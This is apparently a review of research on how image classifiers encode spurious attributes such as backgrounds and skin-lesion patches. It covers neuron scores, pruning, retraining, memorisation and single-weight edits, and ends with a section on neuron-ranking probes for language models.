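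Le and colleagues made the heat maps with the standard Grad-CAM method and averaged over 50 training images. In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, the penultimate units' scores ranged from 0 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.40. Heat maps for units scoring below 0.2 consistently highlighted the lesion, and those for units above 0.7 highlighted the patch. Many units had intermediate scores, and their heat maps shifted between lesion and patch from image to image.

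### Cutting patch units or changing their weights

If the patch units misled the classifier, removing them should help a lot. Le and colleagues set the final-layer weights of all units with scores above 0.7 to zero. They also refitted the last layer on group-balanced data, with and without those units.

| ResNet-18 on ISIC | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
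|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Units above 0.7 cut | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Last layer refitted | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Units above 0.7 cut, then last layer refitted | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Cutting the units raised worst-group accuracy by only three points, from 37% to 40%. Le and colleagues do not report how many units they cut or what happens when they cut the same number at random.

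Refitting helped more, apparently mostly by making the classifier call more lesions malignant rather than by reducing the patch's influence. The accuracy gap between malignant lesions with and without a patch, which shows how much the patch misleads the classifier, was 20 points originally, 19 after cutting, 24 after refitting and 21 after both. Calling more lesions malignant would also explain why the refitted classifier does worse on benign lesions without patches. Benign images outnumber malignant ones by more than seven to one in the training data, and refitting on balanced data removes the resulting preference for "benign".

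Full last-layer retraining, with its penalty tuned for the worst group, raised worst-group accuracy further, to 71%, with 80% of the weights at zero. But the mean score of the units was 0.39, almost the same as before. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82% with 52% of the weights at zero, and the mean score fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. Le and colleagues conclude that retraining changes how the classifier combines its units but does not truly eliminate the spurious attribute.

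However, a classifier can use a patch unit to cancel the patch in a mixed unit, much as equal weights cancelled the background in the earlier rotated pair. Removing the patch unit because of its high score would prevent this correction. The mean score leaves out the signs and sizes of the weights, so it cannot show whether the retrained classifier still relies on the patch.

Retraining may also introduce a new spurious attribute. In the 2023 study, the original ResNet-50 recognised 64% of malignant lesions without a patch and 65% of those with one. After retraining, the figures were 86% and 99%, so a patch now helped the classifier recognise malignant lesions. One possible reason is that Le and colleagues pasted in every patch in the malignant images, whereas the patches in the benign images are real. The new final layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones.

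### Removing connections in earlier layers

Unlike last-layer retraining, the PruSC method from *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) can change what a unit responds to, because it removes connections throughout the network. It freezes all the weights and learns a mask that keeps or deletes each one, with a small penalty for every weight it keeps.

Images with the same spurious attribute tend to form clusters in the penultimate layer, even within one class. PruSC finds these clusters automatically, then trains the mask to push apart images that share a cluster but not a class, and to pull together images of the same class from different clusters. The training needs class labels but no labels for the spurious attribute.

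In the 2025 study, Le and colleagues applied PruSC to the ResNet-18 trained on ISIC, removing 48% of the network's weights and 65% of those in the final layer. Worst-group accuracy reached 73%, close to the 71% from last-layer retraining, but the mean neuron spurious score fell to 0.18. The lower score could mean that mixed units stopped responding to the patch once they lost some of their inputs, or that PruSC mostly disconnected the units that followed the patch, and the mean alone doesn't show which.

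Le and colleagues then tried to isolate the connections that carry the patch. They trained another mask on ISIC without the benign images that contain patches, so the mask had no patches to preserve. They tested the network with only the connections the mask kept.

| Group | Original network | Mask trained without patch images |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 93% |
| Benign, patch | 99% | 93% |
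| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 49% |
| Malignant, patch | 37% | 45% |

(These figures come from the paper's chart. Its text gives 99% for both benign groups and about 49% for both malignant ones.)

After pruning, the patch makes little difference to either class, so the deleted connections carried much of its effect. But accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell by eight points. Those images have no patch to mislead the classifier, so Le and colleagues conclude that these connections also carried information about malignant lesions. This is plausible, but pruning can reduce accuracy for other reasons, especially on the rarer class. A mask of the same size trained on all the groups would have been a useful control.

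They also trained a mask on data excluding benign images without patches. Accuracy on that group fell from 92% to 18%, which they take as evidence of a separate component for benign lesions. However, in the remaining data every benign image had a patch and no malignant image did, so the mask could have learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. But that would not explain why accuracy on malignant lesions with patches rose to 62%.

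### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Le and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Both networks started from ImageNet weights.

| Network and dataset | Mean score, original | Mean score, retrained | Worst-group accuracy, original | Worst-group accuracy, retrained | Final-layer weights at zero, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 0.40 | 0.39 | 37% | 71% | 80% |
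| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 0.23 | 0.26 | 16% | 76% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 0.45 | 0.42 | 46% | 82% | 52% |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 0.14 | 0.14 | 66% | 86% | 37% |

The transformer's scores were lower, and Le and colleagues could not find a clear set of units that carried only the spurious attribute. Its heat maps also tended to be more spread out. The researchers suggest this is because attention lets every part of an image influence every other part. In one of the transformer's layers, for example, several heads attended to the coloured patch while processing a part of the lesion.

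A classifier with a low score can still rely on the spurious attribute. On ISIC, the transformer had the lower mean score, but the patch misled it more. Last-layer retraining also worked at least as well on the transformer as on ResNet-18, so reweighting can help even when a classifier has no units devoted to one attribute.

### How reliable is the neuron spurious score?

The scores for ISIC and Waterbirds are not comparable, because the score a unit gets by chance depends on how much of the image the spurious attribute covers. A unit whose active region is in a random place will score about 0.1 if a coloured patch covers 10% of the image, and about 0.75 if a background covers 75%. A mean of 0.40 on ISIC could therefore show a strong preference for patches, while a mean of 0.45 on Waterbirds could show a preference for birds.

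The transformer's mean of 0.14 on Waterbirds could reflect units that focus overwhelmingly on birds or units with empty heat maps, which can also score zero. We cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing how many heat maps were empty.

The scores also depend on which images were used. About 41% of the ISIC training images have a patch, and an image without one adds nothing to the score. In a random sample of 50 images, even a unit that responded to every patch would typically score about 0.4. Some units reached 0.8, so Le and colleagues must have used mostly images with patches. All the training images with patches are benign, so the scores would be weak evidence of how units respond to malignant lesions.

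Fifty images is also a small sample for units that switch their focus. If a unit is entirely on the patch in some images and entirely on the lesion in others, its score has a standard error of up to 0.07, so some units near the 0.7 cut-off could fall on either side of it by chance. The average also doesn't show the switching, since a unit that is always half on the patch gets the same score as one that is entirely on the patch in half of the images and entirely on the lesion in the rest.

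A heat map shows where a unit is active but not what it detects there. Le and colleagues give the example of a unit that seems to follow the edge of the patch but gets a low score because most of its active region lies just outside the patch.

### Removal with full knowledge of the background

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested how well removal works when the experimenter knows exactly where the background is. They used three networks pretrained on other images and fitted only a linear classifier on the biased Waterbirds data, so the background units in these networks came from general training.

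For each unit, they estimated how strongly its activation depended on each pixel. They then averaged these estimates over the bird's pixels and subtracted the average over the background's pixels. Averaging keeps a large background from getting a high score just because of its size. They kept only the units that depended most on the bird and fitted a new classifier to those.

| Network | Units | Worst-group accuracy, all units | Worst-group accuracy, top-ranked units only | Worst-group accuracy, bird part of the encoder | Worst-group accuracy, all units with balanced data |
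|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 60.2% | 67.7% (100 units) | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 7,392 | 83.5% | 88.0% (350 units) | 87.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 768 | 88.5% | 79.8% (100 units) | 93.5% | 94.6% |

In ResNet-50, keeping the best 100 units closed only a third of the gap to a classifier trained on balanced backgrounds. Keeping more units helped further, up to about 260. In DINOv2, a transformer trained without human labels, keeping the best 100 units lowered worst-group accuracy by almost nine points. Darbinyan and colleagues infer that most DINOv2 units encode both the background and other information.

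They also randomly rotated the activations before ranking them, as Bau and colleagues had done with AlexNet. In ResNet-50, 300 units chosen after rotation gave 55.8%, worse than using every unit. The original units must therefore be partly aligned with the bird or the background. Rotation mattered much less in DINOv2.

The encoder column shows the results when units can be combined. Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear encoder that turns the activations into three sets of numbers, one for the bird, one for the background and one for everything else, and fitted the final classifier to the bird set alone. This closed about four fifths of the gap to balanced training in ResNet-50 and more than four fifths in DINOv2. In RegNetY, the encoder worked no better than selecting units, which suggests that the bird and the background were already fairly well separated across its units.

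A linear classifier on the encoder's output is still a weighted sum of the original units, so the bird and background in ResNet-50 and DINOv2 must lie along largely separable directions that do not match single units. But the comparison with unit selection is not quite equal, because the encoder was trained on data in which all four groups appeared equally often.

### Do "separate subnetworks" and "mixed units" conflict?

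Fits for two attributes can use entirely different units even when every unit is mixed. Take a made-up layer with four units:

unit 1 = bird + ½ background
unit 2 = bird − ½ background
unit 3 = background + ½ bird
unit 4 = background − ½ bird

Averaging units 1 and 2 gives the bird, and averaging units 3 and 4 gives the background. If each fit must recover its attribute exactly, an L1 penalty produces these solutions because they have the least total absolute weight. An L2 penalty gives weights of 0.4 to the main two units and 0.2 or −0.2 to the other two, so a threshold of 0.3 selects the same pairs.

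Qiu and colleagues' method would therefore find two core units, two spurious units and no shared ones, even though all four units respond to both attributes. If we deleted units 3 and 4, we could still recover the background exactly by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1. So Qiu and colleagues' counts for image classifiers are compatible with the mixed units that Le and colleagues describe. The two accounts would conflict only if the core units did not respond to the spurious attribute. Qiu and colleagues showed this for their small synthetic networks, but not for image classifiers. *NeuronTune* (2025), which finds units affected by spurious attributes in another way, similarly notes that a unit it classifies as biased need not represent only spurious attributes.

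More recent work tests the responses directly. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a ten-class version of Dominoes. They replaced either the digit or the photograph with one from another image and measured how much each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer changed. For each channel they calculated

core effect = change from new photograph / (change from new photograph + change from new digit)

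A channel that responds only to the core attribute scores 100%, and one that responds only to the digit scores 0%. Many channels scored around 50%, so they responded to both about equally. When the digits did not predict the label during training, the scores were close to 100%. These scores are stronger evidence of mixing than a heat map, because Chew and Wang changed the attributes themselves. Qiu and colleagues found only five shared units on the same kind of picture, though their version had two classes and they used a ResNet-50.

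Within a channel, however, the two attributes were often separate, with the core effect at single positions in the activation grid close to either 0% or 100%. The network mixes them when it averages the grid into one number for the final layer. Last-layer retraining comes after this step, so it can only reweight numbers that already combine the digit and the photograph.

Chew and Wang replaced the plain average over positions with a weighted one, using a small attention module to set the weights for each image. They trained the module and the final layer together on balanced data. The core effect on the network's final output was 70% originally, 82% after last-layer retraining and 95% with the attention module. Accuracy on minority groups rose from 67.5% to 75.6% with last-layer retraining and to 79.0% with the attention module.

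On Waterbirds, the advantage over last-layer retraining was smaller for networks trained from scratch, at 74.6% against 73.3%. On coloured digits, where the spurious colour covers exactly the same pixels as the digit, the two methods performed about equally well.

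## Can a few channels decide accuracy on the minority groups?

Counts of background units in the last layer range from dozens to hundreds, but *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, published in *Nature Communications* in July 2025, places spurious features in "a small set of neurons". Chenyu You and colleagues found that changing two channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds shifted its training accuracy on a minority group by 12 percentage points. However, their experiments mainly test where the network stores exceptions to the background rule, not where it encodes the background.

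### Setting one to three channels to zero

You and colleagues ranked the channels of all the convolutional layers together, about 26,500 in total. One ranking uses the size of a channel's weights. The other uses the gradient, which measures how much the loss on a group of images would change if the channel's weights changed slightly. They set the weights of the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured accuracy on the training images. The network started from these accuracies:

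| Group | Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.34% | 96.98% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.83% | 35.68% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.64% | 56.98% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97.63% | 96.26% |

The largest shift in a minority group was 11.96 points, after zeroing the two channels ranked highest by gradient. This group must be the landbirds on water, since 22 of its 184 images is 11.96%, and no whole number of the 56 waterbirds on land gives that percentage. The largest shift in a majority group was 2.15 points, after zeroing three channels. If that group was the landbirds on land, the shift was about 75 images.

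These shifts are absolute values, so they could be rises or falls. The gradient ranking also uses each group's own gradient, so the channels tested on landbirds on water may differ from those tested on landbirds on land. The comparison therefore can't show that one set of channels matters to the minority groups but not to the majority.

The ranking by weight size avoids this problem because it selects the same channels for every group. It gave the following shifts, in percentage points:

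| Channels set to zero | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test | Landbird on land, training | Landbird on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 20.72 | not given | 4.55 | not given | 3.70 | not given |
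| 10 | 20.01 | not given | 9.07 | not given | 4.06 | not given |

The minority groups again shift more, but erratically. For landbirds on water, the shift shrinks as the second and third channels are set to zero, then jumps to 20.72 points with five channels at zero. The minority groups are also small, which the percentages don't show. With three channels at zero, the shifts amount to 3 landbirds on water, 6 waterbirds on land and 33 landbirds on land.

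### Memorising exceptions and encoding the background

A network can correctly label a training image of a waterbird on land by recognising the bird or by memorising the image. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, argue that large networks tend towards whichever solution requires less memorising. On Waterbirds, a large network can classify by background and memorise the 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the bird. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, add that memorisation can bring the training loss to zero, which leaves no training signal for learning anything better.

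Channels that store exceptions thus do a different job from channels that carry the background. If an experimenter could remove either kind cleanly, we would expect different results:

| | Background channels removed | Exception channels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Minority groups, training images | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| Minority groups, test images | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| Majority groups | Accuracy may fall | Little change |

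The findings of You and colleagues fit the second column better. They also replaced the selected channels' weights with small random numbers, and for this test they report the direction of each change. Training accuracy fell in both minority groups in every case, by 2.8 to 11.8 points for landbirds on water and by 2.2 to 7.0 points for waterbirds on land. When they set the top channels by weight to zero, test accuracy on waterbirds on land barely changed, even though training accuracy shifted by up to 10.72 points. The evidence is weaker for landbirds on water, where the test shift with three channels was larger than the training shift.

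If the 11.96-point shift was a fall, as the similar 11.80-point change with random weights was, it took training accuracy on landbirds on water from 47.83% to 35.87%, almost exactly the test accuracy of 35.68%. This may mean that the two channels held everything the network had memorised about this group. But You and colleagues don't report test accuracy after removing those channels, so the match could be a coincidence.

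This network had not memorised much, however. It correctly classified only 88 of the 184 landbirds on water in its training data, and at its test accuracy it would have got about 66 right without memorising any. For waterbirds on land, it got 39 right compared with an expected 32, so it had memorised roughly 30 images across the two groups. Memorisation is often much more complete. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes networks that often labelled every minority training image correctly but did poorly on minority test images.

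A network can become less reliant on the background without any change in what it has memorised. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) measured memorisation with an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data. At a setting that wrongly flags about 3% of unseen images, the attack identified 30.9% of the training images in a Waterbirds minority group but only 3.1% in a majority group, which is no better than chance. Last-layer retraining made the network rely less on the background, but the attack still identified 33.2% of the minority group's training images. That method refits only the final layer, so it doesn't remove anything the earlier layers have memorised.

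Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tested reliance on the background directly by showing a ResNet-50 the bird alone and the background alone at intervals during training. For landbirds on land, the scores from the background alone settled much sooner than those from the bird alone. This test measures how the network uses each attribute but doesn't locate either one within the network.

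### How a small change can flip decisions without memorisation

Minority images may also be sensitive simply because their scores are close to the decision threshold. In a made-up classifier, a positive score means "waterbird". The background contributes +2 on water and −2 on land, split equally over 100 units. A landbird contributes between −3 and −1, and a waterbird between 1 and 3, with images spread evenly over each range. An experimenter then changes one channel, which happens to raise every score by 0.24.

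| Group | Scores before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | −5 to −3 | 100% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | −1 to 1 | 50% | 38% |
| Waterbird on land | −1 to 1 | 50% | 62% |
| Waterbird on water | 3 to 5 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy shifts by 12 points on both minority groups and doesn't change on either majority group. For landbirds on water, 12 points is 22 of 184 birds. Yet this classifier has memorised nothing, and its information about the background is spread over 100 units.

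Such a uniform shift is plausible in ResNet-50. The network rescales each channel's output using stored averages, so setting a channel's weights to zero leaves its output at a constant that is usually not zero. But a uniform shift can't fully explain the findings of You and colleagues. It would raise accuracy in one minority group and lower it in the other, whereas random weights lowered both. It would also affect test images as much as training images.

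Minority predictions are fragile in general. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurred the Waterbirds training images and counted how often a ResNet-50 changed its prediction. It did so for about 70% of the images in each minority group, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The test used one dataset and one random seed. Kumar attributes the result to memorisation, but blurring removes a bird's fine detail and preserves the broad colours of the background, so a network that had memorised nothing would also tend to switch to the class that matches the background.

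On CelebA, setting the top channel to zero shifted training accuracy by 10.2 points (about 142 of 1,387 images) for blond men, the minority group. The shift was 4.9 points for blond women, 2.6 for dark-haired women and 0.3 for dark-haired men. *The Silent Majority*, a set of slides by You, Dai and colleagues on the same work, gives a CelebA classifier's accuracy on these four groups as 37.0%, 85.9%, 97.8% and 99.9%. The less accurate the classifier is on a group, the more that group's accuracy shifts. We would expect this from general fragility, and it holds even for blond women, whose hair colour and gender agree with the usual pattern.

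### Were other channels less important?

You et al. applied the tests with noise and random weights to channels they had already selected, so these tests can't replace a control with random channels. The tests vary how the channels are damaged, and the results depend on the kind of damage. Adding a little noise to the weights of the channels ranked highest by gradient lowered minority accuracy by less than one point, but adding it to those ranked highest by weight lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land by up to 9.1 points.

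The slides do include a test of "non-critical" channels, but its results are hard to believe. They are identical to the last digit whether the researchers zeroed 0.01% or 3% of the units. The reported change for landbirds on water, 0.0039%, is less than a hundredth of one image. Even averaged over ten runs, a nonzero change could not be that small.

You et al. also zeroed the top channels within one layer at a time. Accuracy again shifted more on the minority groups than on the majority groups, and the influential channels were spread over several early layers rather than confined to the last few.

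In another test, described in the slides, they returned one layer at a time to its weights from 5 to 40 training passes earlier. They called a layer "sensitive" for a group if this changed the group's accuracy by more than one point, and found more sensitive layers for the minority groups. Small groups pass that cut-off more easily, since one changed prediction is enough among 56 waterbirds on land, but it takes 35 among 3,498 landbirds on land.

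### Fine-tuning with a few channels masked

You and colleagues then tried to make the network rely less on these channels. At the start of each training pass, they copied the network and masked the top 0.01% of the copy's units, which is two or three channels in ResNet-50. They gave the network and the copy differently altered versions of the same image, and used contrastive training to make the network's features similar to the copy's for the same image and different for different images. The loss also included a term for predicting the correct labels.

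Average worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test images rose from 64.0% to 80.9% when they chose the masked channels by weight, and to 77.3% when they chose them by gradient. On CelebA it rose from 47.0% to 55.6% and 57.8%. (The 64.0% comes from a different standard model than the one in the removal tests, whose worst-group test accuracy was 35.7%.)

The improvement is weaker evidence about location than the removal tests, because fine-tuning can change every weight and the improved network keeps all its channels. You and colleagues don't report fine-tuning with random channels masked, or with no masking, so the improvement could come from the contrastive training itself. The choice of loss also mattered, since replacing the squared-error loss on the labels with the usual cross-entropy loss cut the gain on Waterbirds from 16.9 to 7.3 points. Masking 10% of the units by weight, a thousand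 times as many, still gave a gain of 9.8 points. Choosing channels by their gradient on minority images alone did slightly worse than using the whole training set, though it should have done better if the aim was to find where the network had memorised those images.

### How many units must go before a prediction flips?

A different approach is to count the units that support one image's label. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, introduced the method using a small ResNet-9 and CIFAR-10 photographs, 10% of which they had deliberately mislabelled:

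1. Find the channel whose removal should most increase the loss on the chosen image while increasing the average loss on other images as little as possible.
2. Set that channel to zero.
3. Repeat until the network's prediction for the image changes.

Mislabelled images, whose given labels the network can match only by memorising them, took 5.1 channels on average, and correctly labelled ones took 15.7. The channels were scattered over many layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of image.

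*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, using 100 images of blond men and 100 images from the other groups. The images of blond men needed considerably fewer removals, though the paper gives the exact counts only in a chart. But a low count may only mean that an image is close to the decision boundary, as many minority images are. In the made-up classifier, a landbird on water with a score of −0.1 needs a much smaller change in score to cross the boundary than a landbird on land with a score of −4.

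Nanfack and Belilovsky report a second result that is harder to explain by fragility. They removed the channels found for each blond man in turn and measured worst-group accuracy on test images. Accuracy improved in about 75% of cases, even though each removal had made the network misclassify the man whose channels were removed. If the removals had just pushed all scores towards "dark hair", accuracy on other blond men would have fallen. The channels may therefore have stored something specific to single images that interfered with recognising new ones. Comparing these results with the removal of equally many random channels would have strengthened this argument.

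FairDropout forces memorisation into known units. During training, a fixed share of a layer's units is active for every image, and each image also gets its own random selection of the remaining units. At test time the network uses only the shared units. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the image-specific units switched on and about 80% with them off. In a wider comparison of methods without group labels, FairDropout reached 77.8% on Waterbirds, against 57.6% for ordinary training and 89.0% for last-layer retraining. These results show that training can confine much of the memorisation to chosen units, but ordinary training does not necessarily do so.

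### Changing one weight in the final layer

The smallest edit of all comes from Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*. They copy a trained network and refit only the copy's final layer to recognise the spurious attribute, such as a water background. They score each final-layer connection by its activations and gradients to find the one most closely and exclusively tied to that attribute. In the original network, they then replace the weight w of the matching connection with

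w′ = −r(‖w‖² − w² + 1)/w + (1 − r)w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights for that class and r, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the edit. At r = 1, the new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. The method needs some images whose groups are known, because Hakemi and colleagues choose r by comparing the accuracy of different groups, although they say that the method needs no group labels.

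An edit to one weight can still be very large. If w is 0.05 and ‖w‖² is 1, the full edit changes the weight to about −40. On Waterbirds the best r was 13. If that is a percentage, as it appears to be, the weight would become −5.15, about 100 times its original size and with the opposite sign.

The made-up classifier shows why this can work when 100 units share the background equally. Suppose each unit is +1 on water and −1 on land and has a weight of 0.02. Setting one weight to zero lowers the background's contribution from 2 to 1.98 and corrects only about 1% of each minority group. We would have to zero more than half of the weights to correct every image. But if we change one weight from 0.02 to −1.98, that unit cancels the other 99, so the background contributes nothing and every image gets the right label, although all 100 units still respond to the background.

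A single-weight edit therefore depends on finding one unit that tracks the attribute closely and little else, and other units may carry the attribute just as well. Hakemi and colleagues met this problem when they trained a network to separate even digits from odd ones and then tried to make it forget one digit at a time. The edit worked for every digit except 3, which they suggest shares too many features with 8. Similarly, if the unit most sensitive to background also responded strongly to plumage, a large negative weight on it would damage the information about the bird too.

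## How are language-model neurons ranked, and how few does a probe need?

To edit a single unit, an engineer first has to find the right one. Researchers have compared methods for finding units most thoroughly in language models, mainly between 2018 and 2023. They usually looked for grammatical attributes of words, such as part of speech or tense, but the same methods work for any attribute with labelled examples, including spurious ones.

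In this work, "neuron" can mean either a unit inside a transformer layer or a coordinate of the vector passed between layers. Most of the earlier transformer studies count coordinates. Those counts are weaker evidence about how the network organises information, because the vector's axes are arbitrary.

### Four ways to choose neurons

The first method uses the weights of a linear probe. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a probe to predict a word's label, such as "noun", from the activations for that word. The training minimises

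prediction error + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where θ stands for the probe's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the L1 and L2 penalties. Together they let the probe concentrate on a few neurons without ignoring all but one of a correlated group. For a single label, the ranking is simply the order of the absolute weights. For a set of labels, Dalvi and colleagues start with the few neurons that hold a small share of each label's total weight. They then raise that share step by step and add the new neurons to the end of the ranking.

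A second method, greedy selection, adds one neuron at a time, always the one that most improves the probe. With an ordinary probe this is very slow. Choosing 50 of the 768 neurons in one layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, would mean training more than 37,000 probes. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, solved this by assuming that the activations h for each value v of the attribute follow a multivariate normal distribution:

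p(h | v) = N(μᵥ, Σᵥ)

The probability of each value then follows from Bayes' rule:

p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(h | u) p(u)

where the sum runs over all the attribute's values u. To get a probe for any subset of neurons, they just pick out the matching entries of the mean μᵥ and the covariance matrix Σᵥ, so one fit is enough for every subset. The drawback is that the method can misjudge neurons whose activations are far from normal. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) describes another probe with a single set of parameters that works for any subset.

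Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, proposed a third method that needs no probe. For an attribute with two values, it scores neuron i by

rᵢ = |mean activation for the first value − mean activation for the second|

and for more values it adds up the differences over all pairs. This is very fast, but it ignores noise. A neuron whose mean shifts by 2 with a standard deviation of 10 ranks above one whose mean shifts by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, although the second is much more informative.

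The fourth method, k-sparse probing, limits a linear probe to at most k neurons and measures how well the probe performs as k changes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of choosing the k neurons, including differences in means, probe weights and a search for the best possible set.

### What happens to correlated neurons?

These methods can rank neurons differently even in a tiny network. Suppose three neurons encode whether a verb is in the past or present tense, and both tenses are equally common. Neurons A and B average +1 for past and −1 for present. Neuron C is weaker, averaging +0.7 and −0.7. All three have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in A and B has a correlation of 0.8, and C's noise is independent of both.

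If A and B had independent noise, a logistic regression would give each a weight of 2. Because they largely repeat each other, each gets only 2/(1 + 0.8) = 1.1, less than C's 1.4.

| Neuron | Accuracy alone | Probe weight | Gap between means | Rank by weight | Rank by greedy selection | Rank by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2 (tied) | 1 | 1 (tied) |
| B | 84% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2 (tied) | 3 | 1 (tied) |
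| C | 76% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(A and B tie for first place in greedy selection, so the choice of A is arbitrary.)

Ranking by weight puts C first, although it is the least informative neuron on its own, so a one-neuron probe gets 76% instead of 84%. The top two neurons in this ranking, C and A, give 89%, the best result for any pair. Ranking by gap picks the best single neuron, but its top two, A and B, give only 85%. Greedy selection finds the best set at both sizes, but it ranks B last even though B alone predicts tense as well as A does.

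Greedy selection is therefore better for finding the smallest sufficient set of neurons. Ranking by the gap between means is better for removing an attribute, because removal requires finding every neuron that carries the attribute, including near-duplicates.

Like final-layer weights, probe weights depend on the scale of each neuron's activations. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues preferred to select neurons by the probe's performance rather than by its weights, partly because they suspected that weights are sensitive to correlation, variance and the choice of penalty.

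### Keeping the top or bottom neurons

Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking on a translation system and a language model, both recurrent networks of a kind that transformers have since largely replaced. They kept the top or bottom neurons and set the rest to zero without changing the probe. They also trained a new probe on the kept neurons alone. These are the accuracies for English:

| Model and task | All neurons | Share kept | Top, same probe | Bottom, same probe | Top, new probe | Bottom, new probe |
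|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, parts of speech | 93.5% | 10% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| Translation, parts of speech | 93.5% | 20% | 84.1% | 21.5% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| Language model, parts of speech | 92.9% | 10% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 85.8% | 62.4% |
| Language model, parts of speech | 92.9% | 20% | 72.4% | 24.7% | 89.4% | 79.2% |
| Translation, word meanings | 90.1% | 20% | 74.2% | 20.7% | 87.8% | 80.8% |

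The top neurons seem to hold nearly all of the information when tested with the original probe. But a new probe trained on the bottom 20% of the translation system's neurons comes within four points of one trained on the top 20% at predicting parts of speech. The bottom neurons had small weights in the original probe largely because it did not need them.

A baseline that gives every word its most common part of speech, without using the network, is right 91.6% of the time. A probe on the translation system's neurons is only about two points more accurate, and a probe on just the top 20% of them does slightly worse. A probe can thus do well on this task mainly by recognising words.

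In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues repeated the test with the same probe on newer models and added random neurons as a control. They pooled the neurons of all layers, 9,984 in BERT. The tasks range from labelling single words to CCG tagging, which labels each word's role in the grammar of the whole sentence.

| BERT, same probe | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
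|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% |
| Word meanings | 92.1% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 95.0% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 66.8% |
| CCG tagging | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% |

For part-of-speech tagging, the top neurons are far better than random ones, but for CCG tagging they are only four points better. Durrani and colleagues conclude that complex tasks use more widely distributed and redundant information.

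Durrani and colleagues chose the penalties λ₁ and λ₂ partly to maximize the gap between top and bottom neurons, using the same 20% cut-off, so this gap is not independent evidence that the ranking works. The comparison with random neurons is more informative, though the choice of penalties may have affected that too.

### The smallest set that matches the whole network

Durrani and colleagues then trained new probes on more and more of the top-ranked neurons until they were within about half a point of the accuracy of a probe trained on all neurons. The numbers in brackets are for a looser limit of about two points.

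| Task | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | Transformer ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 (250) | 400 (250) | 430 (215) | 368 (153) |
| Word meanings | 400 (250) | 400 (400) | 716 (286) | 307 (307) |
| Phrases | 1,000 (600) | 1,000 (600) | 860 (430) | 983 (614) |
| CCG tagging | 1,500 (698) | 1,500 (734) | 2,365 (716) | 1,014 (675) |

For parts of speech, a probe always needs close to 400 neurons, which is 4% to 12% of the network. Random subsets of image networks showed the same pattern. The count depends heavily on the error limit, since allowing another 1.5 percentage points of error cuts the number of neurons needed for CCG in Transformer ELMo by 70%.

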